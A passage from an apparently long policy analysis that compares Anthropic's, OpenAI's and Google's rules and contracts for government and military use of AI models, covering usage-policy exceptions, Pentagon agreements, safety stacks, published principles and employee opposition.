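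For governments, a sentence in the policy's introduction matters more than the list. Anthropic "may enter into contracts with certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. This clause was already in the 2024 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, before the dispute. Anthropic has not marked any item on the list as one that it will never adjust for a government.

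Anthropic's usage policy does not contain the phrases for the two named exclusions, "fully autonomous weapons" and "mass domestic surveillance". Anthropic said in its complaint that the policy "has always conveyed" its view that nobody should use Claude for these two purposes. That is true in the sense that a general ban on weapons work includes autonomous weapons. But nobody could have told from the policy before 2026 that these were the two restrictions Anthropic would keep if a government asked it to drop the rest.

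### How Anthropic decides on an exception

The company gives a little more detail on a help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. As the page stood in December 2025, the company weighed five things before adjusting its rules for a government body:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed uses
- what the agency has legal authority to do
- how willing the agency is to engage in ongoing dialogue with Anthropic
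- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its uses of AI are under, including legal constraints and public commitments

This is a fairly pure form of graded scrutiny. Anthropic sets no minimum for any of the five factors and does not explain how it weighs them against each other, so it is unclear whether an agency with broad legal powers and weak oversight would get an exception. Two agencies with identical legal authority could get different terms because a legislature watches one of them more closely, which the Pentagon's "any lawful use" formula would not allow. An official might reasonably object to a company grading the quality of democratic oversight.

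The dialogue factor may also help explain the dispute over who approves what. A supplier might want to keep talking to an agency for ordinary reasons, such as learning where the model fails. But Emil Michael believed Anthropic wanted an approval role, so he could have seen a request for such talks as the first step toward one.

In December 2025 the page also limited exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a lower tier of safeguards in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. The June 2024 announcement had the same limit, but it excluded nothing Anthropic sold at the time. By the end of 2025 the limit excluded Anthropic's strongest models, which it had been releasing under the stricter ASL-3 since May. Mythos, a far more capable model, is very unlikely to have qualified. The National Security Agency may have been using Mythos for defensive work that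 needed no exception, or Anthropic may have changed the limit or agreed separate terms. In any of these cases, the December wording is a poor guide to what governments can get from Anthropic now.

### The distance between the texts

Anthropic's published texts differ on whether some uses are allowed. The last column below is based on its statement of February 27, 2026, in which Anthropic supported "all lawful uses of AI for national security" apart from the two exclusions.

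| Use by a US security agency | Public usage policy, November 2026 | Exceptions page, December 2025 | Statement of February 27, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing a foreign official's intercepted messages | No, without the official's consent | Yes, for selected agencies | Yes, if lawful |
| Breaking into a foreign government's network | No | No, if the operation counts as "malicious" | Yes, if lawful |
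| Targeting software, with a person approving each strike | No | No | Yes, if lawful |
| A covert disinformation campaign abroad | No | No | Yes, if lawful |
| A fully autonomous weapon | No | No | No, with today's models |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | No | No | No |

The armed drone boat discussed earlier shows how the public policy and the named exclusion differ. If the boat uses Claude to choose which ship to attack and then attacks it, both forbid the use. If a sailor has to confirm each ship, the named exclusion no longer applies, but the public policy still forbids the use because Claude is doing targeting. The navy's contract would then determine whether it could go ahead.

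Only the contracts could settle such cases, and Anthropic has not published them. Most of what is known about their terms, such as the permission for offensive cyber operations, comes from the litigation. PPC Land calls the document that changed the standard rules a government-specific addendum. Akash Sriram, a reporter who also summarised the complaint, writes that Anthropic loosened many of its standard restrictions for national security work.

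Some of the mismatch has an innocent explanation, since the February statement described what Anthropic was willing to sign, while the help page may have described agreements already in force. Offensive cyber operations are harder to explain. In December 2025, Anthropic told the public that its ban on "malicious cyber operations" still applied under its government exceptions, even though its Pentagon terms at the time permitted offensive cyber operations. The two are consistent if government-authorised attacks are never malicious, which may be what Anthropic meant. But a member of the public reading the page would surely have concluded that Claude was not helping anyone hack.

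### The case for Anthropic's approach

A single set of rules for the public and government agencies would be too loose for the public or too strict for the agencies. Anthropic knows almost nothing about most of the people who use Claude, so it makes sense to forbid all of them to use it to arm a drone. But an army has legal authority to use weapons, and courts and legislators can hold it to account. The public rules wouldn't suit an intelligence service either, because its analysts can't realistically get a foreign general's consent before studying his movements.

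The two exclusions also leave the military many other uses of the technology. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". If an exclusion is agreed in advance, commanders know what they cannot get from this supplier and can buy it elsewhere or build it. That answers much of the government's complaint about a private veto, provided that the terms are clear enough that officials don't have to ask the company what they cover. Words such as "mass" are undefined, so officials would probably have to ask.

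The best evidence that Anthropic means what it says about the two excluded uses is that it lost its largest military customer, and accepted the risk of the supply chain designation, rather than allow them. It could have kept both the contract and its public policy by quietly using its own clause on tailored contracts. In March 2026, after the designation, Anthropic was still describing talks about ways to serve the department that "adhere to our two narrow exceptions".

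That evidence covers only the two exclusions. Anthropic had been prepared to waive the other restrictions on its public list for the Pentagon, including its bans on targeting software and battlefield management. The length of the usage policy therefore does not show how much Anthropic restrains governments.

### Exceptions that outsiders cannot read

In a LessWrong discussion titled *Why is Anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*, a critic had noticed the problem in the help page's wording, pointing to the words "for example". Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of an exception, then adds that all its other restrictions remain, including the one on disinformation campaigns. Another reader took this to mean that no government customer may use Claude for disinformation. The critic thought it ruled out disinformation only under the agreement in the example,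 and that other agreements, which outsiders cannot read, might allow it.

The reading more favorable to Anthropic is probably the more natural one, because a company that wanted to keep the option of allowing disinformation would have little reason to mention it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has permitted such a campaign. But the critic was right that the page does not commit the company to a limit across all its contracts, and what later emerged about offensive cyber operations makes the suspicious reading more plausible than it might have seemed in 2025. The February statement also listed only two exceptions to lawful use, and disinformation was not one of them.

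A similar question about civilian agencies has had less attention. The public policy bars anyone from using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate. The named exclusion covers only mass surveillance, so it would not stop a federal agency from using Claude to follow one American or fifty. To grant such an agency an exception, Anthropic would only have to judge the safeguards adequate, and it has not promised to announce the exception.

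The need for secrecy partly justifies keeping the exceptions private. An agency may have good reasons to hide which office uses a model and on what problem, and Anthropic cannot publish classified terms on its own. But it could list the categories of use it has opened to governments and the restrictions that no contract may remove. The lawsuits have already put some of this on the public record, including the permission for offensive cyber operations and the two exclusions.

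## OpenAI: written principles and layered safeguards

OpenAI has made more of its government terms public than Anthropic has. It has published extracts from a contract for classified networks and, since July 2026, a five-page set of principles that covers police forces as well as armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI had a complete ban on military use when Shoker joined in 2021.

### From a ban to classified networks

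OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, when it rewrote its usage policy and left out the words "military and warfare". Its software projects for the Pentagon became public a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). In the policy's changelog, OpenAI still describes the revision only as clearer and more "service-specific" guidance, without mentioning that it removed the ban. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a company statement that the tools still could not be used to harm people, develop weapons or carry out communications surveillance, but that some national security uses fit OpenAI's mission. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

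In October 2024, on the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) explained how it chose national-security work. It listed democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability as its guiding values, and said its Product Policy and National Security teams led a formal review of each proposed use. Its examples were mild, such as translation, logistics and the study of civilian harm. The values were too general to rule much out, and the only firm limits came from the usage policy, which still barred weapons development.

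The 2025 work was openly military. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) reported that the Pentagon listed the award on June 16, with $2 million paid up front, and that OpenAI was to build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". More detail came out in September 2026, when a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four companies' agreements allowed the Pentagon to brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced, while the companies would advise on its AI strategy, forecast risks and join its tabletop exercises.

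On February 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the platform, which serves three million military and civilian staff. Less than three weeks later, on the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed".

### The February 2026 agreement

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is the kind of term Anthropic had refused. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company argued that it had nevertheless protected its limits better than anyone else by combining several safeguards:

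- three named exclusions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring
- cloud-only deployment, so that the models run on remote servers and never on a drone or other device in the field
- a safety stack that OpenAI runs and can change at its own discretion
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances who help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers who follow the work
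- a right to terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms

These safeguards are supposed to catch one another's failures. Suppose an analyst asks the model to compile files on thousands of Americans. The contract forbids this, and the model should refuse. If the model complies anyway, a classifier may catch the request, and cleared staff may notice the pattern of use. OpenAI could then end the agreement. For autonomous weapons, the company relies mostly on how the model is deployed, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

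OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced their models' guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Usage policies alone are weaker protection, because they only forbid certain uses and the developer may never learn of a breach, whereas a classifier can block a forbidden request as it arrives. If OpenAI's safety stack works on classified networks as described, OpenAI has a kind of control that Anthropic lacked, according to Anthropic's own evidence in court. OpenAI's broader claim, that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, is hard to check because neither company has released its full contract.

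However, a safety stack can only enforce the limits it is given. In the extracts OpenAI released in February, the weapons limit applies only where existing law or policy requires human control, and the surveillance limit also relies on existing law. Both are looser than the three short exclusions at the top of OpenAI's post.

It is also unclear what happens when the safety stack blocks a lawful use. The Pentagon is allowed to use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack. This appears to give OpenAI more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic ever had, even though the Pentagon called Anthropic a security threat partly because it feared such interruptions. The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's terms because officials trusted the company more, or because an unpublished clause limits its discretion.

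Cloud-only deployment is a limited safeguard. A drone with a radio link could take orders from a model in a data centre, although jamming and delay make that a poor design. More importantly, the restriction covers only this agreement. OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, and the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial used those. OpenAI had only ruled out using its models to "direct" an autonomous weapon, so Shoker expected the company to let them serve as part of one and to look for an acceptable role for them within it.

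OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the contract's limits by changing those rules. This became a practical question in June, when NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that, as far as its contributors know, only department policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically, and the department can rewrite its own policy. The published extract of the contract gives the directive's 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers only to what "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. Anyone relying on the rules being fixed at signing therefore has to trust OpenAI's description of the contract or clauses it has not released.

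Critics worried most about intelligence work. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher said the contract did not cover intelligence agencies' work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action and intelligence gathering. The researcher was relaying an assurance from Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships. On March 2 the company announced additional language on surveillance of Americans. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

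### What the contract papers add

The papers that The Intercept obtained include a February 27 amendment that allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, where they help government staff install and use the system. In public, OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard. Both descriptions may be accurate, but an engineer whose job is to make a command's software useful is not an ideal person to report that command for misusing it. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight" that might address this concern, but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is only weak evidence that the companies differ, because the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements.

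A second dispute concerns how often the models should refuse. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that one contract version asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. There are reasons to doubt this, because the lawsuit had asked only for final documents, none of those released was marked as a draft, and a separate paper signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI had accepted a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

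Mistakes in records releases are common enough that OpenAI's account could well be true, and the account fits the company's February statement that it would not remove key safeguards to improve performance. Even by that account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, so a large customer has tried at least once to narrow OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack.

### The July 2026 principles

OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships on July 8, 2026, and introduced them in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). It had held listening sessions for staff and consulted employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also hired David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, to help run the process and give his "independent judgment". The announcement does not include his advice,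 disclose whether OpenAI followed it, or give him a role in later decisions. His involvement is some evidence that OpenAI took the drafting seriously, but it does not provide an independent check on how the company applies the principles.

OpenAI begins the document by conceding much of the government's case. It writes that democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. It also warns that powerful AI can concentrate state power and offers four principles for handling that risk.

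The first principle is to support government uses that benefit people. OpenAI includes uses that involve force or intrude on privacy, and says those decisions belong to governments as long as they answer to their publics and act under the rule of law. The second is to favour partners who share its values. The third is that AI should strengthen democratic institutions and avoid concentrating power, so OpenAI promises to help courts, auditors and legislators understand the technology and to point out where the rules have not kept up with it. OpenAI also says some legal frameworks may have to change before deployment is appropriate, which gives it a reason to turn down a lawful use.

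The fourth principle is that AI should support human judgment and keep humans accountable. OpenAI says this judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", because reviewers may defer to a system, lack time to check it or be unable to intervene. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had said in April that a generation of analysts and service members would need educating to keep applying such judgment.

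From these principles OpenAI derives four categories of use that it does not support:

- **Mass domestic surveillance**, meaning certain kinds of "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring by a government of people within its jurisdiction, along with related abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights.
- **High-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability**, for example when software determines by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention.
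- **Use of force without appropriate human judgment and accountability**, a category that still permits some targeting work under "heightened scrutiny".
- **Evading the law or oversight**, which covers war crimes and genocide as well as avoiding audits, required approvals or elections.

The second category is a real improvement on the February contract extract, where the limit on high-stakes decisions applies only if existing authorities already require a human to approve them. In July OpenAI dropped that condition and said that humans must exercise appropriate judgment over any decision with direct consequences for an identifiable person's rights, liberty or safety. Under the principles, a police force could not defend an automated detention system on the grounds that no statute required human approval.

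The change on weapons is less clearly an improvement. The July principles use the flexible standard of appropriate human judgment. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that they bar the military from using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but those words come from the accompanying announcement's description of OpenAI's February contract, and set a stricter standard. OpenAI calls the contract and the principles consistent and says the principles apply to its existing Pentagon work. But the Pentagon signed the contract, while the principles are OpenAI's own policy, so if the principles turn out stricter in some case, OpenAI would have to enforce the difference through its safety stack or negotiate a change.

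OpenAI also does not categorically exclude offensive military operations, intelligence operations or investigations, because it thinks the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context. This is more candid than saying a technology is not for "offensive" use. Shoker advises readers to be wary when companies say this, and recalls that Google did so in 2018 about object-detection software for Project Maven. But OpenAI's position leaves the public without a simple test of which uses are allowed. When announcing the principles, OpenAI stressed "critical defensive areas", such as cyber partnerships with Japan, Germany and other allies and biodefence work with a model called GPT-Rosalind, but the principles would also let it help an ally attack a network.

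### Choosing governments and safeguards

The principles give the United States a distinctive place because OpenAI is based there and is subject to its laws. OpenAI also expects to work with US allies, arguing that power would shift toward authoritarian states if they acquired advanced AI and democracies did not. An alliance alone is not sufficient, so for allies that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", OpenAI says it will weigh their strategic alignment, their respect for rights, the strength of their oversight and laws, and the risks of the deployment.

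OpenAI names no country that fails this test and sets no minimum for any factor, so a reader cannot tell whether, say, a friendly monarchy with a capable army and no elected parliament would qualify. Even after OpenAI approves a government, each use must also satisfy the principles. If a partner departs from them in a "sustained or systemic" way, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the work. A single serious violation might not count. In a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) likewise said it would work with the Pentagon to "remediate" any non-compliance it found. Most suppliers would treat a valuable customer this way, but the approach makes ending the work look like a last resort.

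The implementation commitments are looser than the February design. OpenAI lists contractual restrictions, rules for model behaviour and engagement with customers as possible safeguards, and says that sensitive partnerships "may require multiple approaches". It says government oversight officials should be able to see how the technology is used in high-risk deployments, with audit logs, misuse classifiers or similar tools added "where the risk warrants". OpenAI also says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee them, which would exclude some secret programmes if applied strictly.

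The principles do not require cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's control of the safety stack or security-cleared staff, all of which OpenAI praised in February. A future customer could therefore run a model on its own hardware without breaching the principles, even though OpenAI said publicly at the time that keeping its models off such devices ruled out autonomous weapons.

### Case law for employees

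OpenAI expects to settle much of this case by case. It promises "a set process" for applying the principles to each opportunity, and says the resulting recommendations will become precedent. Over time, this "case law" should make the principles clearer.

Keeping a record of past decisions is sensible because nobody drafting five pages in 2026 could foresee every request from a defence ministry, and the record makes it harder for OpenAI to approve for one customer what it refused another. If a navy asked to use a model on the armed drone boat discussed earlier, staff would have to apply words such as "appropriate" to a specific patrol area and list of targets. Their reasons would be a better guide to OpenAI's position than the principles alone.

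But OpenAI promises to share this precedent only "with the company", and only as far as legal and security obligations allow. It says it will communicate any resulting changes to the principles "directly", without saying to whom. Common law judges normally publish their reasons, the losing side can appeal, and lower courts must follow the ruling. OpenAI has committed to none of this. It would be deciding on its own sales, and outsiders could not learn that a rule had changed in practice unless OpenAI also changed the written principles. Even within the company, employees without clearances would probably see little of the most sensitive decisions.

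Sharing precedent with staff still has some value. OpenAI's employees have shown they will object in public (some filed a brief in support of Anthropic, for example), and a company that depends on scarce researchers has reason to listen to them. An employee who saw the standard being relaxed could complain or resign. But the people most exposed to a bad decision, such as civilians near a target, can't put that kind of pressure on the company. OpenAI could publish summaries with the customer and operational details removed, as the US tax agency does with its rulings for individual taxpayers. Some military decisions would be too sensitive to publish even in that form, but surely not all of them.

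The principles also don't say who decides. In 2024 OpenAI named the two teams that led its reviews. In 2026 it mentioned "recommendations" without saying who makes them, who can overrule them, or whether safety researchers can block a deal. The people known to work in this area include Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategic initiatives and was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 2 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, as a senior counselor, partly to help its teams understand what national security institutions need.

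Driscoll had left the Pentagon only two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, cites Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University who thought the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Former officials know how commands work, which helps them judge whether human review would be real, but they may also share the customer's view of what is reasonable. Nothing public shows that Driscoll or Zier rules on individual requests. However, OpenAI has not said who does, so the concern is hard to dismiss.

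### What the usage policy and Model Spec add

The rules for ordinary customers are much stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. Customers may not compile or monitor people's private information without authorisation, use biometrics to identify people remotely in public spaces in real time, or predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. They also may not automate high-stakes actions in national security, intelligence or law enforcement without human review.

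The November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* requires customers to get OpenAI's approval before using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. The equivalent rule in the October version did not mention law enforcement. The November version also requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, though software that only builds a model into its own features is exempt from this second requirement.

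Like Anthropic, OpenAI relies on exceptions for government work. It may exempt a particular partner from "certain restrictions" after considering the use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. But it says all customers must comply with the prohibitions in the July principles, so on paper no exception can override them. Anthropic's public policy has no such minimum. The protection this minimum gives depends on the principles, which contain terms that still need interpreting, such as "appropriate" and "unconstrained".

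The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says that "across all deployments" they should never facilitate war crimes, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. That appears to include government models, which Anthropic's constitution may not cover. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on October 29, 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these prohibitions unchanged.

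The Model Spec rules out mass surveillance of anyone, whereas the Pentagon exclusions bar it only domestically. OpenAI does not seem to treat this as a separate promise to foreigners. In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI cited the Model Spec but wrote of preventing "mass domestic surveillance". It also called the spec's behaviour standards "commercial", which makes it less certain that the Pentagon's models follow them in full. The red lines don't mention conventional weapons, so a model could follow them and still help plan a lawful air strike. The model would often be unable to determine from one request whether a strike was lawful.

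### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military technology at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contract documents cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. She said the companies had announced "firm red lines" long after signing contracts that covered "autonomous systems". OpenAI answered that its signed agreement contains all three exclusions and that its tools block uses that violate them. Goodfriend's evidence shows how closely OpenAI's engineers work with the people they are supposed to restrain, which the company's public statements had made easy to miss. It does not prove a breach, since "autonomous systems" can mean cyber defence software or an unarmed vehicle.

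Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says the companies have a conflict of interest in forecasting the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, and she would prefer independent assessments. Her criticism also applies to the third principle, under which OpenAI offers to teach the institutions that oversee its customers. OpenAI says it is not the right body to oversee governments, and it repeated this when it launched an initiative in August to help oversight bodies (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). That answers a charge that OpenAI is taking over the government's job, but not Khlaaf's complaint that officials would be learning about a product's dangers from its seller.

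OpenAI's broader reply to complaints about private rule-making is that legislators should settle the hardest questions. In July it said it supported efforts to pass laws on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but it named no bill and proposed no wording. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's questions for Zier still included which military uses OpenAI wanted Congress to restrict.

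## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: general commitments and cloud contracts

OpenAI lists uses it will not support. Google did too until February 2025, when it removed the list from its AI principles. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent computing power and storage to governments, so an agency can keep its data, run its own software and use an AI model on one company's servers. A rule about the model may not cover the agency's stored data or its other software.

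### Google's 2018 list

Google wrote its list after employees protested against its supply of AI to Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google chose not to renew the contract, and Palantir and other contractors later took over the work.

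That June, Google published seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application it would not pursue. It called the principles "concrete standards", but they varied in how specific they were. Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", without naming the norms, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The last category was technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would proceed with risky work if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

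The weapons ban clearly covered missile guidance software, but it is less clear how it applied to a general-purpose model, which has no single principal purpose. If a military headquarters used such a model to rank targets, Google would have had to decide whether that was an "implementation" that directly facilitated injury.

The list in Google's 2018 principles also did not keep the company out of military work abroad. Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, was running while the principles were in force. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen employees who protested against the project.

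Still, the list had some effect. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned from Google's main AI laboratory, says in the critical account *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

### What Google removed in 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks for it. They also described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments that share democratic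 values should work together to support national security.

They did not mention dropping the promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson referred the news agency AFP to the same post when it asked about the change.

| Subject | 2018 principles | Since February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No specific exclusion |
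| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No specific exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Work should stay consistent with their widely accepted principles |
| Benefits and risks | A test for work with a material risk of harm | A test for specific work in general |

Google therefore kept the balancing test and dropped the two exclusions that could have overridden it. The current *AI Principles* also promise "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. That wording was still on Google's page on September 24, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies.

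The argument about democracies is a reason to work with democratic governments, but it doesn't by itself explain why Google had to remove a ban on weapons. The 2018 text already allowed the company to sell translation, logistics and cyber defence to any democracy. The argument also needs the premise that democracies will need AI weapons to keep up with their rivals and that Google should help supply them. Many people believe this, but Hassabis and Manyika did not say it. They also did not say which governments count as democracies, or what Google would do if a democratic government wanted to use AI undemocratically.

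According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner replied that a real principle has to be fixed beforehand, because it is meant to hold even when breaking it looks worthwhile. Hassabis is partly right, since the test dates from 2018. But outsiders could also learn two of the answers in advance from the 2018 document, which the 2025 version leaves out.

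### The classified Gemini agreement

On April 27, 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to make Gemini, its family of AI models, available for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the amendment and said it included API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the models. The main terms have come out through the press. According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* and Tom's Hardware:

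- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful governmental purpose".
- The models "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, which here includes selecting targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

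Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that a contract creates a duty with words such as "shall not", whereas "should not" imposes "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". He also thought Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use by the Pentagon, and noted that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances.

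Google's clause addresses the case where the navy lets Gemini choose targets for the armed drone boat discussed earlier and nobody checks its choices. The clause mentions target selection, so it is more specific than Anthropic's exclusion. But on Bullock's reading, the navy could still use Gemini this way if the law allowed it, and if a filter blocked the requests, Google would have to help adjust the filter. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack.

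Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That evidence is incomplete, and Bullock acknowledged to Nolan that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances. But the known details of Google's agreement give little reason to think the company can stop a lawful use it objects to.

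The phrase about human oversight is also ambiguous. It may apply only to autonomous weapons, in which case Google disapproves of all domestic mass surveillance. If it applies to both uses, an agency could monitor millions of Americans without going against even the "should not", as long as an official suitably oversaw the work.

Google's 2025 contract already gave the company an advisory role. Documents obtained by The Intercept show that Google was to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" deployment and brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. The seminars might improve how officers use these systems, but officers can ignore the advice.

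### Whether the "consensus" binds anyone

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that, after the deal, a Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The article added that Google and OpenAI both claimed to have these red lines, but that critics said the commitments relied on contract language that was not legally binding.

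Google's press statement seems to bind no one. The Pentagon is not a party to it, and the reported contract wording does not appear to make it a duty. Google gave its view of how people should use AI but did not commit to any action, such as cutting off a customer who uses it otherwise.

The consensus is also limited. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on contractual limits on these same two uses. The government and Google seem to share only wording that leaves "appropriate" undefined, much as the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons does. They do not appear to agree that a supplier may enforce that wording.

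In a staff newsletter on the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the consensus differently, writing that Google supported the consensus "regarding lawful use of AI". His wording suggests that companies have agreed on the law as the standard, whereas the public statement suggests that they have agreed on two uses to avoid. If both are accurate, Google may object to a use and still let the Pentagon go ahead with it.

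The public statement has some value. If reporters found that an agency was using Gemini to compile files on millions of Americans, Google could not easily deny having taken a position, but it could say it had no right to intervene.

### The employee letter

Hundreds of Google employees had written to Pichai asking him to refuse the deal and all other classified defence work. They argued that AI systems can centralise power and make mistakes. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) published extracts from the letter on April 27, the day Google signed. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* quotes them as saying that their concern included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but "extends beyond" these.

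The employees' demand was broader than Anthropic's. Refusing all classified work would have ruled out translation and fleet maintenance, two of the uses Google cited when it defended the agreement. The employees probably asked for this because nobody at Google could see how the Pentagon was using the model. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan worried that the military would use colleagues' work in ways they "cannot see or verify", in Nolan's paraphrase.

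About 600 people had signed by the time Google agreed to the deal, and the anonymous researcher put the later total at around a thousand, well short of the thousands who opposed Maven in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Many employees may also not have known what was happening. Google did not announce the agreement internally, and according to a DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer, managers had repeatedly said the company would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

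Before Google signed, it had a detailed 25-page proposal from Turner for a middle course between refusal and "any lawful use". The proposed contract language would have ruled out targeting without human control while permitting missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed each one by at most ten days. Management could have overruled it, but any overruling would have appeared in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner says he never received an assessment. Google may have had reasons Turner never heard for rejecting the plan. The Pentagon might also have refused the terms, since it had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

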